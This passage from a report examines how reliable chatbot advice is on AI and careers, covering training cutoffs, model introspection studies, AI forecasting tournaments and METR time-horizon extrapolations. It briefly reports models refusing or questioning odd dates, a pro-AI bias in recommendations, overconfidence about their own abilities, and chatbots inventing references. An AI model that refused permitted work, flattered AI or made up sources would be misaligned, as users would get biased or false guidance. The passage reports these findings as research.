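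Verb tense is also very different from beliefs about AI, which the study didn't test. But the study does show that a model can state the right date while other things it learned stay tied to the old one. Qian and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. The instruction changed how the model described its knowledge, but not the knowledge itself. Likewise, telling a model "today is December 5, 2026" doesn't give it any test results from 2026.

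*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that some odd dates in the system prompt lowered the benchmark scores of Llama models by ten points or more. In those cases, the models refused to answer or questioned the date in 11% to 52% of their responses. Other model families did not lose accuracy in this way.

Search is the best remedy for a model's outdated beliefs because it can bring in information that nobody had when the developer trained the model or wrote its prompt. But the chatbot has to detect when it needs to search, and Pęzik and colleagues point out that models with search can fail to detect that a question depends on the date. "Can AI prepare a tax return?" is such a question, but it doesn't mention a date. The search results may also be old, or come from a company selling tax software.

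### Whether a model has special knowledge of itself

If a model could examine its own abilities directly, its prediction about whether it can do payroll would deserve more weight than another model's prediction about it. Researchers say a model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence doesn't have.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced what became the standard test in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of the reply it would write, such as the second character, without letting it write the reply first. Before training, models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behavior raised its accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%.

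That improvement alone doesn't show privileged access, because another model might learn as much from the same examples. The researchers therefore trained GPT-4o on records of how a Llama model behaved, and compared its predictions with Llama's own. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model. But the method failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting properties of a story, and closing a company's books is much more complex than predicting those properties.

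*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raised an objection to comparisons of this kind. Two models with different training data may differ in ways that make one better at predicting itself, even without introspection. For example, Llama's behavior may be easier for Llama to learn than for another model.

Later results conflict. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict each other as well as they predicted themselves. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of an answer helped predict its behavior more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reported privileged access in leading models, but the skill didn't transfer easily between tasks. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence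 as mixed, which seems fair.

Some experiments look at what models do instead of what they say about themselves. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a game in which a model can answer each question or pass it to a teammate. A model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should pass on those questions. The correlation between choosing to answer and having been right in an earlier test was at most 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. In a second game, the researchers told models that their earlier answer was wrong, without showing it, and asked for a different one. To do this well, a model has to work out what it would have said. Several models changed their answers more often than when told only that the response had been lost, but two of them may just have been answering more randomly.

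The most direct evidence comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which tested whether models notice changes to their internal state. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on ordinary text, and injected the difference during an unrelated conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought about loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and they almost never reported one when Lindsey had injected nothing.

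An introspective report depends on the model's internal state, whereas a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" may be correct only because its training included the phrase. Lindsey describes introspection in models as "highly unreliable and context-dependent", though it may be improvable. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained models to detect changes to their internal states with up to 95.5% accuracy. But detecting that the idea of shouting is active is a very different skill from a model predicting whether it can reconcile a bank account.

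*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the study closest to the student's situation. Blandfort and Pawar asked nine models, three of them in two versions, to predict their own results on nine evaluations, and compared the predictions with several alternatives. One evaluation measured ability in different subjects. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual results.

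| Basis of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Ability only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the test | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Its account of itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Its account of AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

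Models predicted much better when they saw the questions, but no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. The leading models were no better at this than the smaller ones. Models mostly struggle with the same subjects, so there was little about any one model's ability that was particular to it. This is why other models' measured results predicted so well. It also gives the student another reason to prefer measurements, even of other models, to the chatbot's opinion of itself.

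### Why self-knowledge doesn't extend to successors

A model that could examine itself perfectly would know exactly which accounting tasks it can do in December 2026, but the student will graduate in about 2030 and use other models. What those models can do depends on training data, computing power and methods that today's model can't learn about by examining itself.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished 39% of its runs within 5% of the duration requested in the prompt. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, managed 63% with the same surrounding software. With perfect knowledge of itself, Sol could have predicted its own result but not Astra's, which depended on how OpenAI trained a different model.

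Even a small amount of retraining can make a model's self-knowledge out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behavior, the training changed that behavior, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave. Binder and colleagues had more success in a similar test, where they altered a model's behavior and its predictions changed to match. But the altered model was predicting its own behavior, and the earlier version had no way to foresee what the retraining would do.

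Introspection can at most provide a starting point for a forecast, and measured results can do that too. The rest of the forecast has to come from evidence about how AI systems are changing.

### Whether chatbots describe AI as weaker than it is

Training text about older models plausibly makes a chatbot underrate current AI, but no published study seems to have tested this directly. A fairly simple test would use tasks on which researchers measured the best AI systems after the chatbot's training cutoff. They would ask the chatbot, without search, how often those systems succeed, and compare its answers with the measurements.

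The closest evidence is about how well models predict their own speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who also ran the ProgramBench timing experiments, had three newer agents predict how long 222 tasks would take them. The share of predictions that were too long ranged from 63% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found that models overestimated their time on a task by a factor of four to seven, and often predicted minutes for work that took seconds.

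The models do predict that they will be faster than people, sometimes by a lot. Claude Fable 5 predicted that rebuilding a program called LuaJIT would take it 480 minutes and a skilled human 240,000 minutes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that they would be slightly faster than "a frontier AI agent", although both were frontier AI agents themselves. This could be because their idea of frontier agents was outdated or because they were biased in their own favor. Either way, a model can overestimate how long AI takes to do a task without underestimating what AI can do.

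Other evidence points the other way. Barkan and colleagues found that models are overconfident about which tasks they can complete. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found that AI appeared in about three quarters of their top-five recommendation lists, usually in first place. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 7.5 percentage points more than for comparable jobs. This bias toward AI as an attractive field could push the student toward an AI degree, but it doesn't show that the models overrate what AI can do.

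A chatbot could be too pessimistic about AI in general but too optimistic about a particular task it has just read. Until someone measures this, the student can't know whether to assume that AI is better or worse than the chatbot says.

### Checks a user can run

The student can start by asking the chatbot for its training cutoff and comparing the answer with the developer's website. The chatbot's answer is often too early. Pęzik and colleagues found that Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year before the date its developer gave, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although its knowledge extended to about September 2023. Developers' dates aren't exact either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, and that the release date is a firmer limit. If the cutoff is a year old, the chatbot's answers about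 "current" AI will be at least a year out of date unless it searches.

Next, the student can ask for a dated source for each claim about what AI can do, along with the model tested, the test date, and the task. The student should open the source, because chatbots sometimes invent references or misreport real ones. The publication date isn't enough, since an article from November 2026 may describe a test of a 2024 model. If the chatbot can't provide a source, the claim may still be true, but the student can't tell how old it is.

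The third check is to ask the same question in new conversations with search on and with search off, ideally three times each because answers vary by chance. The answer should be a number, as with "What share of freelance projects can the best AI system complete as well as a professional?" If the answers are 3%, 4% and 3% without search and 16% every time with it, what the chatbot learned in training is probably out of date. If they are 3%, 20% and 9% without search, the chatbot has no stable estimate. Matching answers are reassuring only if the search found test results from after the training cutoff, because otherwise both sets of answers may come from the same old articles.

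## Producing a forecast with a language model, and how accurate such forecasts are

The student wants to know about the 2030s, so even a chatbot that knew everything about AI in December 2026 would have to use that knowledge to estimate the probabilities of later events. Developers have built systems that make such estimates for elections, share prices and wars, and tournaments have scored hundreds of thousands of their forecasts. The best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve (get a definite answer) within a few months. Career questions take years to resolve, and people rarely score forecasts about them.

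### How a forecasting system works

A forecasting system is usually one or more ordinary language models plus software that guides them through a research procedure. One of the most accurate comes from the company Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material, filters it for relevance and date, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then analyzes their reasoning and gives the final probability.

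Suppose the student asks a system like this whether Britain's four largest accounting firms will hire fewer graduates in 2028 than in 2025. The sub-questions might be how many graduates the firms hired in each of the last ten years, what they have announced for 2027, and how much of a trainee's audit work AI already does. The system would run several searches for each. The filter should then remove pages that are about American firms or out of date, such as a 2023 article on what AI can't do.

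Five models read what is left and give probabilities of 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 95% (all invented). The fifth model gives 95% because it mistook a rumored hiring freeze for a confirmed one. The average is 69%, but the median is 65%, and it would still be 65% if the mistaken model had given 75%. Many systems take the median for this reason. Cassi's final model can instead read the arguments, and it might detect the mistake or repeat it. Neither method helps if all five models read the same wrong article.

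Many systems finish by recalibrating, usually with the Platt scaling described earlier. If p is the original probability and q the corrected one, then

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p)),

where a and b come from the system's past forecasts and their outcomes. A value of b below 1 pulls every forecast toward 50%, which suits an overconfident system. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, 65% becomes 61% and 95% becomes 89%. A review by the forecasting site Metaculus, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), reports that this correction improved the Brier score of bots in its tournaments by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

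Search probably matters more than any other step. The review cites a live test of one system, AIA Forecaster, in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. It also found that the top five bots running GPT-5 in a scaffold scored 5 to 11 points more per question on Metaculus's scale than a bot that gave GPT-5 a single prompt. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold raised scores by as much as roughly six to twelve months of model progress.

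### Accuracy on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, a model can't have learned the answers in training.

Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

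In 2024, the median forecast of ordinary people ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd as better models arrived. The best model at that time, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

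In July 2026, about four months before that central estimate, the institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the superforecasters about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were 0.14 to 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it, since a small real difference could also produce them.

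AI had already matched superforecasters in May on dataset questions, which involve looking up long series of numbers and working out base rates, tasks that suit language models. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment because many are about one-off events. Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, argues that some market questions, including the one about Messi, are dataset questions because sports databases or climate records can settle them. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but it is right about the Messi question.

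### Accuracy against professionals on FutureEval

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments, FutureEval, in which developers enter forecasting bots. ForecastBench relies on an old set of human forecasts, a problem FutureEval addresses by having ten professional forecasters with strong records answer some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots took part in the spring 2026 tournament and that the professionals answered 99 of the same questions. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

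Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b / h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the humans gave it 50% and the bots 40%, the bots score about −22. Zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
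|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of −0.26 is like giving 49.9% to something the professionals gave 50%. Two equally good teams would end up at least this far apart by chance about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

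One season has too few questions to detect a small difference between the teams. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, or about 3.6 points either side of the average. Narrowing it to one point either side would take about 13 times as many questions, or around 1,300. The improvement since mid-2025 is far too big to be noise, but the tournaments can't show which team is now slightly better.

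The best individual forecasters are still human. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. This is fairly strong evidence of human skill, because with 274 bots and only ten professionals, luck alone would more likely have put a bot first. Bots do much better as a team if only the best are included. The ten best bots nearly matched the professionals in summer, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

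Other contests are similarly close. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. He now works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots, but the Cup's leaderboard is public.

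### Objections to these comparisons

Good Judgment's main objection to ForecastBench is that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. The 39 superforecasters also hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although Good Judgment cites research showing that teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December.

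This objection mostly doesn't apply to FutureEval, because its professionals made new forecasts each season and could talk to each other. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as evidence for its side, but the spring and summer results have since superseded that evidence. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised the opposite objection, that comparing one model with the median of many superforecasters is unfair to the model because a crowd's median usually beats its members. This matters less for Cassi, which also combines several forecasts.

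A more serious objection for career advice is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the prediction-market price, so a system can do well by copying it. For example, if a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens sells for 36 cents, the price implies a probability of about 36%. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what copying is worth. ForecastBench now uses a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B) for a Brier score of B adjusted for difficulty. Always answering 50% scores about 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. These were the scores on market questions in August:

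| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The simple models would have done better by repeating the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about leading models and found that superforecasters added much more information.

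Copying doesn't explain how Cassi caught up with the superforecasters, because they saw the prices too. AI systems also do well on dataset questions, which have no betting price to copy. The 51.5 comes from models without search, so it understates what a full system could do on its own. But the student can't count on a price, because there is no active betting market in the number of accounting trainees in 2035. A system that depends on other people's forecasts will have little to work with.

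Good Judgment also describes a test in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100% while the market's stayed in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve did cut rates. One correct forecast is weak evidence, but Good Judgment says the superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

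That test was a backtest, in which the AI forecasts events that have already happened. Backtests are quick and inexpensive to run, but the AI may have already seen the outcome in its training text or in a search result with the wrong date. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't help, as with GPT-5 and the financial facts. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an earlier system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, slightly better than a human crowd's 0.0952. Without recalibration it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, and the result didn't replicate on other questions. The *Financial Times* controlled for training cutoffs, while ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid leaked outcomes by asking about future events.

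With hundreds of entries, some will do well by luck. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that partway through the Summer Metaculus Cup, only two of the humans and two of the bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. FutureEval guards well against this by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and scoring it on another, but ForecastBench has no such safeguard. Dominus found that Cassi beats the market price if tested alone, and argued that this test is fair because the institute had already singled Cassi out. But the institute had done so because of Cassi's performance on the same leaderboard, so luck could have helped Cassi both to be singled out and to beat the market price.

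### An ordinary chat reply

These results are for purpose-built systems, but the student is probably using an ordinary chatbot. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It used several AI agents for research, took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. This process is very different from a chatbot writing a reply in ten seconds. The system gave a probability of 7%, while Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody will know until 2040 whether these were good forecasts.

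*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated in November that ordinary models were about six months behind specialized systems. The gap is probably wider in a normal conversation, because a student who types "Will AI replace accountants?" provides none of the setup that Metaculus uses to test ordinary models. Metaculus gives the model a summary of the news, today's date and exact rules for what counts as a yes. It also asks for the outcome if nothing changes, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to happen. The model then forecasts five times, and Metaculus combines the answers.

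Even with that help, the best single-prompt bot came 18th of 173 in spring 2026. A similar bot had come second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, before developers got better at building scaffolds. Metaculus also ran eight models at both normal and high reasoning effort, and all eight scored higher with high effort. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points at high effort and 4.6 at normal effort.

The student can copy part of the procedure by naming an event and a date, turning on search and the slower reasoning mode, asking for the base rate first, and taking the median answer from several new conversations. This should help, but it doesn't reproduce Cassi's full system.

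### Questions that take years to resolve

The spring FutureEval questions all resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench's evidence on its best systems may cover even shorter periods. The version of Cassi's system that Dominus examined has May 10, 2026 in its name, and the institute announced parity on July 16. If Cassi submitted that version on May 10, none of the forecasts behind the result covered more than about ten weeks.

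The student needs forecasts for five or ten years, and being good at short ones may not be enough. Metaculus's prompt tells models to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible advice for a tournament in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved to no. But suppose there is a 3% chance each quarter that an accounting firm hands its bank reconciliations over to AI. The forecast "no change" will be right 97% of the time over one quarter. Over ten years, the chance of no change is

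0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30.

A system that has learned to predict no change would be right about nearly every quarter but probably wrong about the decade. It can avoid this mistake by calculating the chance of a change over the decade from the chance in each quarter, but this requires a good estimate of that quarterly chance and of whether it is rising.

Recalibration doesn't solve this, because today's systems have no ten-year forecasts that have resolved. By the time a forecast for 2036 resolves, the model that made it will be long out of date.

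### Accuracy by topic

Few results by topic are available. The spring FutureEval tournament covered subjects from elections to AI, but its report breaks down the team results by question format instead. The bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions and lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. The multiple-choice result is weak evidence because there were only nine such questions. In July, Alexander read the evidence as showing that bots were very slightly better than top humans at finance and very slightly worse at everything else. If he is right, a system may be better at projecting accountants' pay from past figures than at predicting whether a regulator will let AI sign an audit.

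Career questions are also often conditional. The student might ask how likely they are to find work if they train as an accountant, or whether firms will hire fewer juniors if AI can close the books. Each later link in the chain from today's models to jobs is a conditional forecast too. According to Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional forecasts about a year ago and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

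Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell the student what difference training as an accountant would make. Suppose 90% of people who do this training find a job. Some of them would have found one whatever they studied, because they are organized and good with numbers. The effect of the training is a causal question, and nobody can observe the same student both with and without it. The institute is studying causal forecasts using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which gives them a correct answer to score forecasts against.

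AI itself seems to be an unusually hard topic to forecast. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, that year. One surprise doesn't show that 5% was wrong, since events with that probability should happen one time in twenty, but a long run of errors in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated progress over the last 18 months. Some experts still doubt that AI is a special case.

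Favoring the status quo may be part of the explanation, though this is a guess. It produces accurate forecasts on most tournament questions but poor ones in a field that changes as fast as AI. A forecasting system could therefore be excellent on average and still give the student too late a date for when AI will be able to close a company's books.

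## Projecting AI progress from past trends

If forecasters do badly on AI by assuming that little will change, they could instead assume that AI will keep improving at its recent rate. A person or a chatbot can make this kind of forecast with a few past scores and some school mathematics. The method has predicted some benchmark scores fairly well a year ahead. But the student needs a forecast about accounting in 2030 or later, and most of the available trends come from programming.

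### Extending a curve

Suppose the best AI system scored 20% on a bookkeeping benchmark in December 2025 and 50% in December 2026 (both numbers are invented). A straight line through these points gives 80% in December 2027 and an impossible 110% a year later. Forecasters therefore usually fit an S-shaped curve, which flattens out near 0% and 100%. The standard one multiplies the odds of success by the same factor each year. The odds are 1 to 4 at 20% and 1 to 1 at 50%, so they quadrupled. If they keep quadrupling each year, they will be 4 to 1 (80%) in December 2027 and 16 to 1 (94%) in December 2028.

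*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares this one-step method with a two-step one. The first step uses a straight line to predict a model's general ability score from its release date. The second uses an S-curve to predict its benchmark score from its general ability. Suppose the best model has an ability rating of 1,400 and ratings have been rising by 80 points a year. The first step predicts a rating of 1,480 next year. If every 80 points has quadrupled the odds of success at bookkeeping, the second step predicts that the success rate will rise from 50% today to 80%.

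The two-step method helps because its second step can use data from every model with both scores, while the one-step method uses only the few record holders. Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of general ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

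In a test on 38 models and six benchmarks, each method fitted a curve to older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 12.5 percentage points when predicting benchmark scores directly from release date, 9.5 points through Elo and 8.2 through PC-1. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how far off a four-year forecast would be.

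A forecast also has to specify the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, with a simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. That gap is as large as a year or more of progress on many benchmarks, so Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for simple scaffolds and the best ones.

### METR's time horizon

A score of 94% on a bookkeeping benchmark doesn't show how big a job AI can handle. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tries to measure this with the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

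Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR wrote 228 software tasks and paid engineers to attempt them, usually about four per task. A task's length is the average (geometric mean) time of the attempts that succeeded. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid times, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead. Each model then tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The last step is to fit a curve to the model's results:

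log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b. If a = 3 and b = 0.6, the horizon is 2⁵ = 32 minutes.

A firm that hands its accounts to AI will want it to succeed more than half the time. On the same curve, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is only about 6.5 minutes.

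The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

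The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual engineers would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, and testing this requires data that METR hasn't published.

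### From a 12-hour horizon to 2030

How fast horizons double depends on the years measured. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. Over 36 months, it grows by a factor of about 35 if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 512 if it doubles every four months.

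METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so this starting point is conservative. The table projects the time horizon to February 2029, during the student's third year, and to June 2030, when the student graduates. A working year here is 2,080 hours.

| Date | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
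|---|---|---|
| February 2029 | 424 hours (about 11 working weeks) | 6,144 hours (about 3 working years) |
| June 2030 | 2,070 hours (about 1 working year) | 98,304 hours (about 47 working years) |

By graduation, at the slower rate, AI would have a 50% chance of finishing a software project that takes an engineer a year. At the faster rate, it would have the same chance of finishing one that takes an engineer 47 years, a whole career. It's hard to say what a 47-year task is, since people would normally split it into smaller ones.

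A more useful question for the student is when AI will manage a particular job. Suppose a small company's audit takes 300 hours (an invented figure) and AI is as good at auditing as at programming. To reach 300 hours, the horizon has to grow 25-fold, which is 4.6 doublings. That would happen in autumn 2028 at the slower rate and in late summer 2027 at the faster one. Both dates fall before graduation, so in this case which rate is right hardly matters to the student.

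The assumption that AI is as good at auditing as at programming matters much more. Even within AI companies, real work seems much harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's horizon for its own work and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the projected horizons were estimated from the models' general ability scores, not measured by METR.

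Closing a 33-fold gap takes five more doublings, which would delay the audit date to autumn 2031 at the slower rate and to spring 2029 at the faster one. Whether AI gets there before the student graduates now depends on the doubling time. The delay could also be longer. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected from June to October, and if the gap keeps widening, the delay will grow too.

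### How earlier forecasts turned out

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI, on how far AI would advance by the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with what happened. Three of the survey's benchmarks also appear in the forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made a few weeks later for January 2026. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, on which human experts score 1. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, OSWorld tests computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems.

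| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | no forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | no forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

Pimpale and colleagues predicted 87% with the best scaffolds and 54% with a simple one, though their list of contributions gives 85% and 55%. The actual 80.9% is a top published result, so it is comparable only to the higher forecast, which was four to six points too high.

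Their RE-Bench forecast assumed little effort on the scaffold, which partly explains why it was too low. They had also fitted their curves mostly to models that predate reasoning models, and warned that this might make the forecasts too low. Many of the survey's more optimistic respondents correctly expected reasoning models to do well on RE-Bench. People can account for a new training method even when the data used to fit a curve predates it.

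Some people forecast Cybench scores less accurately because they ignored the past trend. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and found that many, instead of extending that trend, had argued that the benchmark was hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might alarm people.

The survey's forecasts were less accurate on the effects of AI outside benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but actual revenue reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the bolder respondents expected would have led to only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected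 2%, and about 0.6% did.

Most of these forecasters had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They probably expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, yet they underestimated revenue by half. This error should worry the student more than the errors on benchmarks, since a career depends on how employers use AI.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and had done well in the survey, had to revise her 2026 forecast within weeks. In January, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra set her median forecast higher than this, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up, and she gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Then Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra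 (2026) wrote that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra, who works at METR, had followed the trend and adjusted it upward, but her forecast was apparently still too low. The 12-hour estimate is very rough, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also relied on other evidence. Of the 19 tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

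Adjusting the trend upward can fail too. In early 2025, Greenblatt thought the horizon might reach eight hours by August because AI companies were greatly expanding a kind of training that suits programming. In August, he found that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but nowhere near that fast.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A trend in AI progress reflects the people, computers and methods that produced it. If AI starts doing much of the research, the old rate may no longer apply.

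METR looked for evidence of this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

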